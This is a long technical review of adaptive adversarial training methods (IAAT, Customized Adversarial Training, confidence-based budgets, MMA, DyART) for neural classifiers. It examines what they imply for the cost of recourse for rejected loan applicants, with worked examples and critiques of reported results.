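| IAAT | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

Under attack, IAAT is more accurate than the fixed-radius model at radii of 4 and 8 and less accurate at 12 and 16. It leads at the smaller radii because it classifies more images correctly without an attack. An attack with a radius of 8 overturned correct decisions on about 1.9% of all images for the fixed-radius model and 8.1% for IAAT. Some of the images in IAAT's 8.1% will be difficult ones that only IAAT classified correctly, but it still leaves more correct decisions close to the boundary.

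When a lender correctly rejects an applicant who is close to the decision boundary, that applicant has low-cost recourse. These results suggest one reason why recourse might have a lower cost under IAAT than under fixed-radius training: IAAT protects some correct decisions less.

### Customized Adversarial Training

Customized Adversarial Training, the method of Cheng and colleagues, also gives each example its own radius εᵢ, but starts it at zero. At every update, PGD attacks the example with a radius of εᵢ + η, where η is a fixed step. If the attack fails, εᵢ grows by η; otherwise it stays the same. The model then trains on the example that this attack produced, so each update needs only one attack per example, whereas IAAT can need three.

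In their experiments η was 0.005 and the cap was 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an image withstands every attack, its radius reaches the cap after seven updates. If its boundary is fixed at 0.012, the radius stops at 0.010. The radius can never fall, even if the boundary later moves closer. *CAT*, a 2022 conference paper by Cheng, Lei and colleagues, changed the rule so that a successful attack resets the radius to zero. The radius of the image with its boundary at 0.012 would then cycle through 0.005, 0.010 and 0.

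The second part of the method changes the labels. Ordinary training aims for 100% confidence in the correct class, even for an input that an attack has moved right up to the boundary. Cheng and colleagues argue that a good two-class model should be evenly split there. They therefore soften the target as the radius grows:

ỹᵢ = (1 − cεᵢ)yᵢ + cεᵢu

Here yᵢ puts all its weight on the correct class, u is a random set of class weights that add up to one, and c is 10. When the radius is at the cap, cεᵢ is 0.31, so the correct class keeps 69% of the weight. With ten classes, it gets another 3% from u on average.

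In credit data, softer labels would allow that an applicant who earns more may really have become a better risk. But the labels would soften by the same amount if she earned less, because the formula uses only the size of the radius, not the direction of the change. The 2022 algorithm also recomputes the label after resetting the radius. So when an attack succeeds, the model trains on an input that has crossed the boundary but still has a target of 100% for the original class, which the softer labels were supposed to prevent.

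In 2020, Cheng and colleagues reported a CIFAR10 model with 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under PGD with a radius of 8/255, where the best earlier result in their comparison was 58.6%. The 73.4% may overstate the model's robustness. Its accuracy fell to 61.9% under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples. They also note that accuracy levelled off as they made the attack larger. A large enough change can turn any image into a different one, so a flat curve suggests that the attack was failing to find the errors.

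In their checks, increasing PGD to 500 steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the model remained robust to adversarial examples made on other networks. Their ablation is more informative about radii. Neither individual radii nor softer labels significantly improved robust accuracy on their own, and the large gain appeared only when they combined the two. They say their method reduces to IAAT when c is zero, which is true of the objective, but the two methods update their radii differently.

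### Budgets set by a formula

IAAT and Customized Adversarial Training find a radius by trial and error. A formula can instead calculate it from the model's output on the unperturbed example. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, take the probability that the model gives to the correct class, subtract the highest probability of any wrong class, and call the difference d. The radius is then

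εᵢ = ε × exp(αd)

where ε is 8/255. With their CIFAR10 setting of α = 0.58, a confident correct decision gets about 14.3/255, a tie gets 8/255 and a confident mistake gets 4.5/255.

IAAT is meant to end the protected region where another class begins. Fakorede and colleagues instead want stronger attacks to train on, because a small change to a confidently classified image barely raises the loss and so contributes little to training. They state as a theorem that, at the same radius, the loss increases more for the example whose initial loss is higher. This can't be true of every network, since a small change to an image can sharply reduce a model's confidence even when it starts high, but it may well hold as a tendency.

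Every correctly classified example has a positive d, however close it is to the boundary, so its radius is larger than the base radius. If a lender used this formula and training succeeded, every correctly rejected applicant in the training data would have a higher minimum recourse cost than under fixed-radius training at ε.

The formula also uses confidence as a stand-in for distance from the boundary. Our applicant, whose score is −1, is 0.143 from approval in ℓ∞. If the lender turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, the model rejects her with 73% confidence, and d is 0.46. With a base radius of 0.10, her radius would be 0.131, which is less than her distance from the boundary. Multiplying the score function by ten leaves the boundary where it is but raises d to almost 1 and her radius to 0.179, which extends past the boundary.

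A second version replaces d with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from that of the correct class. This measure is never negative, so no radius falls below 8/255. With ten classes and the paper's setting of α = 0.62, an example that the model misclassifies with complete confidence gets a radius of about 9.7/255, while one whose probability is split evenly between all ten classes gets 8/255. It is odd that the confident mistake gets the larger radius, since the rule is meant to give more vulnerable examples smaller radii.

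Fakorede and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. On CIFAR10 with a large network, the first formula raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 54.2%, and clean accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%. They used a uniform radius of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and say that starting with this smaller radius helped clean accuracy, so the formula may not account for all of the gain.

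In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use larger radii for confident examples to address another problem, the sudden loss of robustness in fast adversarial training. This method saves time by using one-step attacks, but a model can learn to resist only those attacks and abruptly lose its robustness to all others. They found that large perturbations of low-confidence examples could trigger this collapse, while high-confidence examples tolerated them. In one test, they divided each batch into 32 groups by confidence and reduced the radius for the least confident group from 8/255 to 4/255. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

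Their method ranks the examples in each batch by the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With a batch of 128 and their default settings, the radius in units of 1/255 is

εᵢ = 8 + 2 × [tanh(rᵢ − 8) − tanh(120 − rᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the rank and tanh is a function that switches from −1 to 1 around zero. The switch is so sharp that about 110 of the 128 examples keep a radius of almost exactly 8. Only a handful at each end move to about 4 or 12. Zhao and colleagues say that they rank from most to least confident, but the formula would then give the most confident examples the smallest radii. To match their description, rank 1 has to be the least confident example.

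Because the rank is relative, the same example can get a different radius in a different batch. Varying the radii had a modest effect. Without it, clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7% and accuracy under PGD fell from 60.4% to 59.5%. Under AutoAttack, the full method reached 48.1%, slightly below the 48.9% of an earlier one-step method.

### What "no fixed radius" leaves in place

These methods remove the single ε from the objective, but whoever trains the model still has to choose several numbers that influence the radii. In units of 1/255, the main settings were:

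| Method | Starting radius | How it changes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAAT, CIFAR10 | 8 | up to 0.19 per epoch | none stated |
| IAAT, ImageNet | 16 | up to 0.4 per epoch | at least 4 |
| Customized Adversarial Training (2020) | 0 | up by 1.3 or no change | at most 8 |
| Vulnerability-aware, first formula | 4 for 80 epochs | recalculated from d | about 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Confidence-ranked | set by rank | recalculated for each batch | 4 to 12 |

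The starting value can greatly affect accuracy. When Balaji and colleagues left out the warm-up on CIFAR-100, their larger network's clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.5%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 24.4% to 13.7%.

The step size can also act as a hidden cap on the radius. Suppose a lender used IAAT's CIFAR10 settings, rescaled to features that run from 0 to 1, with an income range of €0 to €200,000. A radius could then change by only about €150 of income per epoch, or €15,000 over 100 epochs, so its final value would depend heavily on its starting value. Hardy and colleagues report that IAAT produced a different spread of radii on each of their three tabular datasets. These results must depend on some choice of step size, smoothing constant and starting radius, because IAAT can't run without them, although Hardy and colleagues write that the model "did not consider any hyperparameter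 choices".

All of these methods also kept the norm fixed at ℓ∞, which protects a box of equal width in every feature. An individual radius changes the box's size but not its shape, so the lender still has to account for differences in effort when scaling the features.

Only training examples have individual radii, so a new applicant's floor also depends on which defaulters in the training set are nearby and how far training has protected each of them.

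The radius can change during training and still be the same for every example. In Fakorede and colleagues' first 80 epochs, every example has a radius of 4/255. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider group of methods that change the attack's settings from one stage of training to the next. If the final stage uses the same radius for every example, the conflict between close neighbours remains.

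Reweighting the loss leaves the radius alone and makes some examples count for more in the average:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

According to Fakorede and colleagues, most reweighting methods give the largest weights to the most vulnerable examples. IAAT would shrink the radius of a defaulter close to the boundary, whereas reweighting puts more emphasis on protecting him out to the full ε. If reweighting succeeds, the applicants who were closest to approval lose their low-cost recourse.

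## Training at the decision boundary to enlarge margins

IAAT and the confidence formulas choose a radius for each example and train on an attack within it. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) instead use the example's margin, its current distance from the decision boundary, as the radius. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), looks for the nearest point where the model's decision flips, then trains the model on that point with the example's original label. This pushes the boundary away from the example.

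Each time MMA moves the decision boundary away from a correctly rejected applicant, it raises the cost of her recourse, so it matters to a lender which applicants' margins MMA enlarges and when it stops.

### The objective

MMA's objective treats correctly classified and misclassified examples differently:

min over θ of Σ (i correct) max(0, d_max − d_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ)) + β Σ (j wrong) J_θ(xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here d_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the margin of example i, and d_max is a threshold that the lender chooses. If a correctly classified example has a margin below d_max, it adds the difference to the objective; otherwise it adds nothing. J is an ordinary classification loss, and β is its weight.

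Suppose d_max is 0.30 in ℓ∞. If our applicant would default, her margin is 0.143 and she adds 0.157 to the sum. A defaulter 0.35 from the boundary adds nothing. A repayer whom the model wrongly rejects has no margin to enlarge, so MMA trains on her as natural training would until the model approves her.

The objective adds up the shortfalls, so below the threshold it favours a large average margin. Ding and colleagues contrast this with the older hard-margin support vector machine, which maximises the smallest margin. The difference can change the cost of recourse. Suppose a lender looks only at income and has one defaulter at 0.40 and three repayers at 0.60. The support vector machine puts the boundary at 0.50. Lowering it by 0.01 takes 0.01 from the defaulter's margin but adds a total of 0.03 to the repayers'. With a d_max of 0.15, MMA's objective is therefore lowest at 0.45, where recourse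 costs the defaulter 0.05 instead of 0.10. With three defaulters and one repayer at the same incomes, the best boundary would be 0.55 and recourse would cost each defaulter 0.15.

### Why lowering a loss enlarges a margin

In fixed-radius training, the attack searches a region that stays the same whatever the model's parameters are. The margin is harder to optimise because it is itself the result of a search whose limits depend on the model:

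d_θ(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ subject to L_θ(x + δ, y) ≥ 0

L is the logit margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It is negative for a correct decision and zero on the boundary. If our applicant would default, L is the lender's score, −1. Changing θ moves the boundary and so changes which δ satisfy the constraint. There is a formula for the answer in a linear model, but generally not in a neural network.

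Ding and colleagues call the solution δ* the shortest successful perturbation. They state in Theorem 2.1 that a gradient descent step on L_θ(x + δ*, y), with a suitable step size, increases the margin d_θ(x, y). Intuitively, the step makes the model classify the nearest boundary point correctly, so the nearest error is then further from x.

Proposition 2.1 gives the exact gradient when the loss and the norm are smooth and δ* is unique:

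∇θ d_θ(x, y) = C · ∇θ L_θ(x + δ*, y), where C = ⟨∇δ‖δ*‖, ∇δ L⟩ / ‖∇δ L‖₂²

As printed, C is positive, so the margin would grow with the loss. The appendix's solution for C is missing a minus sign, and restoring it makes the formula agree with the theorem. For our applicant in ℓ2, C should be −1/5. If the lender lowers the constant in the score from −4 to −4.1, the loss at every point falls by 0.1, and her margin grows by 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.22.

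The ℓ∞ norm and many neural networks are not smooth. For networks built from ReLU units, which have kinks, Proposition 2.2 gives a weaker result, that some change in the parameters lowers the loss at δ* and that such a change enlarges the margin. Both propositions apply to one example at a time, so a step that enlarges one applicant's margin may shrink another's.

The logit margin loss causes a practical problem when there are many classes. Its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and Ding and colleagues found training unstable. They replaced it with a soft version that combines the scores of all the wrong classes:

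L_soft = log Σ (j ≠ y) exp(fⱼ) − f_y

With K classes, the two losses satisfy

L_soft − log(K − 1) ≤ L ≤ L_soft

For ten classes, the two losses can differ by up to log 9, or about 2.2, and the soft loss gives a margin no larger than the true one. For two classes, log(K − 1) is zero and the losses are identical, because the sum has only one term and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The soft loss is therefore exact for a lender who only approves or rejects applications.

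In practice, MMA trains with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The cross-entropy gradient is the soft loss's gradient multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong classes. This probability is one half on the soft boundary, so the two gradients differ by the same factor at every boundary point. MMA leaves out C, which can vary between examples in a neural network, so it enlarges the average margin only indirectly.

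### Finding the nearest boundary point

No known method can reliably find δ* for a neural network, so MMA approximates it for each correctly classified example:

1. Run PGD with the length stored for the example at its last search, or a preset length the first time.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting change.
3. If the model still makes the correct decision there, search further out along this direction, up to 1.05 × d_max. Otherwise, search between that point and the original example.
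4. Halve the interval ten times, each time keeping the half in which the decision flips. Use the crossing as δ* and store its length.

Suppose our applicant's stored length is 0.10 and d_max is 0.30. PGD raises both of her features by 0.10, which gives a score of −0.30, so the model still rejects her. The search then covers lengths from 0.10 to 0.315. The model approves her at the midpoint, 0.2075, and at 0.154, but rejects her at 0.127 and 0.140. After ten halvings, the interval is 0.0002 wide and contains the true distance of 0.143. MMA then trains the model to reject an applicant with an income of 0.543 and savings of 0.593.

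Like any PGD attack, this search can overestimate a margin. If it finds no point across the decision boundary, MMA treats the margin as larger than d_max and stops enlarging it, even though the boundary may be close in another direction.

Ding and colleagues also found that training only on boundary points made the loss very flat around each image. This could weaken the method's search for those points, because PGD had little gradient to follow. They therefore trained on a weighted sum of the loss on unperturbed examples (one third) and the MMA loss (two thirds).

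In their CIFAR10 experiments, a network trained without the extra term and with a d_max of 32 (in units of 1/255, as in all the ℓ∞ results for CIFAR10 below) had 53.7% accuracy under PGD with a radius of 8. Accuracy fell to 46.3% when they also used adversarial examples made on other models. With the extra term, the figures were 50.2% and 47.2%, so PGD alone was less misleading. The term also lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4%, which is surprising because it rewards clean accuracy. They attribute this to PGD finding better boundary points on a steeper loss, so that training puts more pressure on robustness.

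### How MMA differs from IAAT

MMA measures the distance to the boundary again each time it trains on a correctly classified example, instead of adjusting a stored radius in small steps. For the earlier image with its boundary at 5, IAAT needed 16 epochs to lower the radius from 8 to 5. If PGD finds the right direction, MMA measures about 5 the first time it trains on the image.

Both methods train on misclassified examples without perturbing them. MMA gives full weight to the loss on a misclassified example. For a correctly classified example, it gives the clean loss a weight of one third and, if the example's margin is below d_max, gives the loss at its boundary point a weight of two thirds.

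MMA stops training on an example's boundary point once the margin reaches d_max, whereas IAAT has no such upper limit. A lender using a d_max of 0.10 would therefore stop pushing the boundary away from a rejected applicant whose recourse already costs at least 0.10. That cost could still rise, because the clean loss and training on other applicants also move the boundary. Choosing d_max raises the same questions about norms and feature scaling as choosing ε.

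### What fixed-radius training does to a margin

The same analysis helps explain how fixed-radius training can fail. Suppose a training step lowers the worst loss within ε, and call the worst loss before the step ρ. The nearest point with a loss of ρ then moves outwards, or at least no closer. Theorem 3.1 in *MMA Training* works out what this means for the margin:

- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero. The point is on the decision boundary, so the step raises the margin itself.
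- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative. The loss reaches ρ before it reaches zero, so the step raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive. The loss reaches zero first, so the step raises only an upper bound.

The margin can shrink even when its upper bound rises. Our applicant's ℓ∞ margin is 0.143, and with an ε of 0.20, the worst score an attack can reach is +0.40. Suppose a training step changes the model to 2 × income + 2 × savings − 2.2. The worst score falls to +0.30, so the step improves the fixed-radius objective for her. The upper bound on her margin, which is the distance to the nearest point with a score of +0.40, rises from 0.20 to 0.225. But her score is now −0.50, so her margin falls to 0.50/4 = 0.125.

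A single step can also shrink the margin when ε is smaller, but not below the new lower bound. These statements hold for the logit margin loss, and only approximately for cross-entropy.

The theorem suggests that training with a large ε should work better if ε starts small and increases gradually. On CIFAR10, training with ε fixed at 24 gave a clean accuracy of 10.9%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. When Ding and colleagues increased ε from 0 to 24 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4%.

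They also tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR10 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 under fixed-radius training with an ε of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with a d_max of 3.0. They conclude that fixed-radius training neglects difficult images. But they define the margin of every misclassified image as zero, and the two models misclassified 34.8% and 17.9% of test images. Much of the difference may therefore come from misclassified images rather than correctly classified images close to the boundary.

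### Results on MNIST and CIFAR10

Ding and colleagues tested each CIFAR10 model with 320 PGD attacks per image at each radius. Ten targeted the model directly, and the rest were generated against the other 31 models in the comparison. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes TRADES, a variant of fixed-radius training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

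| Training | No attack | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 | Radius 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed radius of 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| MMA, d_max of 12 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, d_max of 32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

MMA's clearest advantage is that d_max needs less careful tuning than a fixed radius. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while raising a fixed radius from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16 points. MMA with a d_max of 32 also did much better against attacks of radius 16 than training with a fixed radius of 8, at almost the same clean accuracy. However, its lead against attacks of radius 8 was only 0.7 points, and a second MMA run with a different random seed scored 1.2 points lower than the first.

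Attacks of radius 4 overturned correct decisions on 19.5% of all images under MMA with a d_max of 32 and 17.4% under training with a fixed radius of 8, so MMA left slightly more correct decisions close to the boundary.

The ℓ2 results are similar. On CIFAR10, Ding and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error for 1,000 test images. MMA with a d_max of 2.0 and fixed-radius training at 1.0 had almost the same clean accuracy, and their average distances were 1.03 and 1.01. A quarter of the images were within 0.26 of an error under MMA and within 0.30 under fixed-radius training. If distances in credit data behaved like this, the average cost of recourse would be about the same under MMA as under a well-chosen fixed radius.

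MMA compares more favourably on MNIST, though fixed-radius training did better when its radius was increased gradually. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a d_max of 0.45, MMA had a clean accuracy of 99.0%, and 85.2% under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.4. Fixed-radius training at 0.3 had the same clean accuracy but only 0.2% under these attacks, and training at 0.45 from the start failed completely. When Ding and colleagues increased the radius gradually to 0.45, fixed-radius training reached 87.3% under the same attacks. They suspect that MNIST is easy enough for one schedule to work for all examples.

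### Stronger attacks

Fakorede and colleagues write that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack. The original evaluation supports this for CIFAR10 with ℓ∞ attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and used it to test published models, including MMA and the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, was:

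| Model | Test | Previously reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | CIFAR10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| MMA | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 89.6 | 88.5 |
| MMA | CIFAR10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

MMA remained ahead on MNIST and lost almost nothing on the ℓ2 test. The CIFAR10 comparison is less direct than it looks because different teams trained the models. Fakorede and colleagues later compared the two training methods on the same type of network. MMA was slightly better under a 20-step PGD attack (57.1% against 56.1%) but much worse under AutoAttack (44.5% against 51.9%). They used their own learning rate and batch size for both methods, which may not have suited MMA, but a gap of more than seven points is hard to attribute to tuning alone.

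One of AutoAttack's components targets nine wrong classes in turn. It left MMA with 41.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% under the untargeted version, which looks for any error. The difference was smaller for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 44.3% accuracy under the targeted version and 46.0% under the untargeted one. MMA's own search during training is also untargeted, so it may have missed nearby boundaries with particular classes and overestimated the margins.

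A lender's model can make only one wrong decision about each applicant, so this weakness may not carry over to credit data. The standard form of AutoAttack cannot test this, because its targeted loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, which a model with two decisions does not have. PGD could still overestimate robustness for other reasons, such as a flat loss, so a test of MMA on credit data should use more than one kind of attack.

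### Later margin-based methods

Later work also aimed to enlarge margins but estimated them differently and changed which ones to enlarge first. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) stays close to MMA. It trains on clean examples and perturbed ones, placed on the decision boundary where possible. After each epoch, it updates its estimate of each margin and uses the new estimates to perturb the examples in the next epoch.

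In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) calculated how a single fixed-radius training step at 8/255 affects the margins of a batch of images. They did this for two partly trained CIFAR10 networks, one from natural training and one from adversarial training. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of the images in one network and 29.4% in the other. Because these figures come from one step, they do not show that the same images' margins shrank over the whole of training.

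Their method, DyART, calculates the gradient of each margin and puts the most effort into the smallest ones. The gradient extends Proposition 2.1 to the ℓ∞ norm and keeps the scale factor that MMA leaves out. For a correctly classified example with margin R, the cost is

h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

where r₀ plays a similar role to d_max, and a larger α gives more priority to small margins. For the lender with one defaulter at 0.40 and three repayers at 0.60, MMA's objective put the boundary at 0.45. With an α of 20 and an r₀ too large to matter, DyART's cost is lowest at about 0.473. Recourse then costs the defaulter 0.073 instead of 0.05. As with reweighting, the extra protection falls on the applicants closest to approval.

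Finding exact boundary points was too slow for training, so Xu and colleagues use a soft boundary, as MMA does. In both methods, the soft boundary coincides with the exact one when there are only two classes. DyART ignores misclassified examples when it enlarges margins, so it needs a period of natural training first.

An older method (Elsayed et al., 2018) avoids the search by treating the model as linear around each example. It estimates the margin by dividing the difference between two class scores by the size of that difference's gradient. This estimate gives the correct ℓ2 margin for our applicant, 1/5, but can be far off when the boundary curves. It is negative for misclassified examples, so the same loss term can correct an error and then enlarge the margin. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, say it is unclear which parts of these methods contribute most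 to robustness. DyART changed the margin estimate, the cost function and the treatment of errors together, and its training also used 10 million generated images.

Other recent methods, such as those of Fakorede and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, use the model's confidence instead of measuring the distance to the boundary. This avoids the computation a search requires, but a lender could no longer use the radius to tell how far an applicant is from approval. Zhao and colleagues also adjust the training labels based on the size of the perturbation and whether the model misclassifies the perturbed example.

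## What the experiments on income and credit data found

Hardy and colleagues compared IAAT and MMA with natural and fixed-radius training on records of people's incomes and debts. They presented the results at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in August 2023. *Towards Improved Recourse Trade-offs with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Hardy, 2023), a master's thesis from that March, had described the same experiments.

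Both versions present the results in charts, with a few sentences on each and no tables. Most of the findings therefore show the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

### Three datasets and 21 small networks

The first dataset is Adult, which Krishna and colleagues also used. It starts with 20 features, but Hardy and colleagues removed the categorical ones to make training and attacks easier. The second, HELOC, has 21 features and contains credit bureau records for 9,871 people with a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on a house. The model predicts whether each person will repay within two years. The third, Give Me Some Credit, has 11 features and covers 150,000 borrowers, and the model predicts who will default.

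The reported share of positive labels is 76% on Adult, 48% on HELOC and 93% on Give Me Some Credit. A positive label on Give Me Some Credit must mean that the borrower did not default, since no lender could survive a 93% default rate. On Adult, a positive label should mean an income above $50,000, but about 76% of individual incomes in the United States were below that in 1994, so the reported share matches the lower earners instead.

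Hardy and colleagues most likely gave the size of the larger class. If the models treated a low income as the favourable decision, the people in the recourse tests would be those predicted to have a high income, and recourse on the Adult dataset would mean changing their features until the model predicted a low one.

The experiments used seven networks for each dataset: one with natural training, one with IAAT, one with MMA, and four with fixed radii of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Every network had three hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, the default in CARLA, a software library for comparing recourse methods. On HELOC, each network has about 600 adjustable parameters. The recourse tests ran Growing Spheres, SCFE and C-CHVAE, with CARLA's default settings, on a sample of 1,000 rejected people from the test data.

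The paper uses "AAT" both for IAAT and for adaptive training in general, so some of its findings could refer to either. In the thesis, Hardy uses "IAAT" for the specific method, which settles most of these cases.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Hardy and colleagues measured accuracy and, because two of the datasets have far more people in one class than the other, the F1 score for the smaller class. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of the class's members that the model identifies, and precision, the share of people the model assigns to the class who belong to it. A model that approved everyone in Give Me Some Credit would be 93% accurate, but its F1 score for defaulters would be zero.

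On Adult and HELOC, fixed-radius training tended to lower both measures, and larger radii lowered them more. MMA left them roughly unchanged. IAAT lowered them about as much as fixed-radius training with a radius between 0.05 and 0.10. The written results describe no such trend for Give Me Some Credit.

The accuracy scale for Adult is marked only from 0.70 to 0.85. Predicting the larger class for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.76, so even the best model was probably only about ten points more accurate than that.

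For robustness, they attacked each model with PGD at radii of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which

f(A_ε(x)) ≠ f(x)

where A_ε(x) is the altered input that the attack finds within ε. This counts changed decisions, whether or not the original decision was correct, and so aims to keep robustness separate from accuracy.

The robustness results may favor less accurate models. PGD normally increases the loss against the correct label, so if the model already has the wrong answer, the attack pushes the input further into the wrong class and the decision rarely changes. Using the model's own decision as the label would avoid this problem, but the description of the experiment doesn't specify which label was used.

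Fixed-radius models were much more robust than the adaptive ones against attacks inside their training radius, but tended to lose robustness faster beyond it. MMA gave smaller but steadier gains over natural training across the five radii.

This pattern follows from where each method leaves the decision boundary. Suppose fixed-radius training at 0.10 leaves everyone's distance to the boundary spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.20, while an adaptive method spreads the distances evenly between 0 and 0.40. An attack that always finds the boundary would have these success rates:

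| Attack radius | Fixed radius of 0.10 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 50% |

A lender would prefer the first model if it expects only small manipulations, but might prefer the second if it fears larger ones. Hardy and colleagues add that the success rate is an imperfect test of adaptive training, because the method assumes that some "attacks" really do change a person's class.

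The experiments also estimated the distance to the decision boundary for each of 1,000 inputs by finding the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. These distances were more spread out under the adaptive methods than under fixed-radius training. According to the theoretical section, every fixed-radius model has a sharp peak in its distances, but the charts don't seem to show this in every case. Judging by the scales of the HELOC charts, no bar reaches 10% for the models trained at radii of 0.05 and 0.10, while the natural model's tallest bar reaches about 10% or more.

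Under MMA, the distances "closely match that of the natural model, despite its improved robustness." These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the attack success rate at a given radius is the share of inputs whose distance is no larger than that radius. Two models with the same distribution of distances must therefore be equally robust on those inputs. Either the match is loose, or the 1,000 inputs were not typical of the test data.

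The IAAT radii are spread differently on the three datasets. Hardy and colleagues take this as a sign that some datasets are naturally more vulnerable than others, which makes a single radius hard to choose. IAAT's settings could also explain part of the difference. All three charts stop at 0.20, which may be due to a plotting choice, a cap on the radii or a shared starting value.

### The cost of recourse

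The main measure of cost is the average ℓ2 distance between a rejected person and the counterfactual the search returned. Both adaptive methods gave lower recourse costs than fixed-radius training on all three datasets and all three searches. Under MMA, costs were "consistently competitive with natural training."

Hardy and colleagues also measured the low-cost recourse rate, because an average can hide what happens to the people closest to approval. The rate is the share of counterfactuals with an ℓ∞ cost below 0.05, meaning that every feature changes by less than 0.05. They left out C-CHVAE because it doesn't minimise distance between the original features. The smallest fixed training radius is also 0.05, so a fixed-radius model that fully protected every rejection would have a rate of zero.

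The low-cost recourse rate was higher under both adaptive methods than under fixed-radius training, and under MMA it was again close to that of natural training.

The charts' scales give some idea of the sizes involved, because a scale usually ends near the largest value it has to show. The highest marked values were:

| Measure | Adult | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
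| Low-cost recourse rate, Growing Spheres | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Low-cost recourse rate, SCFE | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recourse cost (ℓ2), Growing Spheres | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Recourse cost (ℓ2), C-CHVAE | 2.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Recourse cost (ℓ2), SCFE | 5 | 10 | 2 |

These limits cover all seven models together, so they don't show how the training methods rank. They suggest that the choice of search has a large effect. On Adult, the low-cost rate seems to reach about 30% at most with Growing Spheres but about 70% with SCFE, and the gap is wider on HELOC.

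A person's true distance from approval doesn't depend on the search method, so differences between the costs found by Growing Spheres and SCFE come from how the two methods search. Growing Spheres may have missed many nearby counterfactuals because it relies on random points. Or SCFE may have returned changes that stopped just short of the decision boundary, which would lower the measured cost without getting anyone approved. SCFE's costs on Adult are also about four times those of Growing Spheres, so a few very distant counterfactuals may have raised its average.

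The study didn't measure the share of recommendations that work, which would help to separate these explanations. That share could also affect the comparison between training methods. The searches may have failed more often on fixed-radius models, as they did for Krishna and colleagues. If the averages left those failures out, the remaining people would mostly be those closest to approval, and the true advantage of adaptive training would be larger than it looks. If the averages included the failures, the error could go either way.

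The cost comparison also depends on whose costs enter the average. Suppose a natural model rejects three people whose recourse costs are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, which average 0.20. A second model moves the boundary 0.05 further away, so their costs rise to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. It also rejects a fourth person, whom the first model approved, with a cost of only 0.02. The average falls to about 0.19, although recourse now costs more for each of the first three people. Using the same 1,000 people for every model would avoid most of this problem, but it isn't clear whether Hardy and colleagues did so.

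### Distance from real members of the favourable class

A counterfactual that requires only a small change is of little use if it describes someone unlike any real borrower who repaid. Hardy and colleagues therefore measured manifold proximity, the distance between each counterfactual and real examples of the favourable class, in two ways. The first is the average ℓ2 distance to the five nearest such examples. The second is the average distance to all such examples within a sphere around the counterfactual, with a radius equal to 20% of the average distance between two points in the dataset.

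The paper reports both measures only for Growing Spheres. Counterfactuals were closer to the favourable class under adaptive training than under fixed-radius training on every dataset. The paper suggests that this, together with the lower costs, may mean that adaptive training produces more natural decision boundaries.

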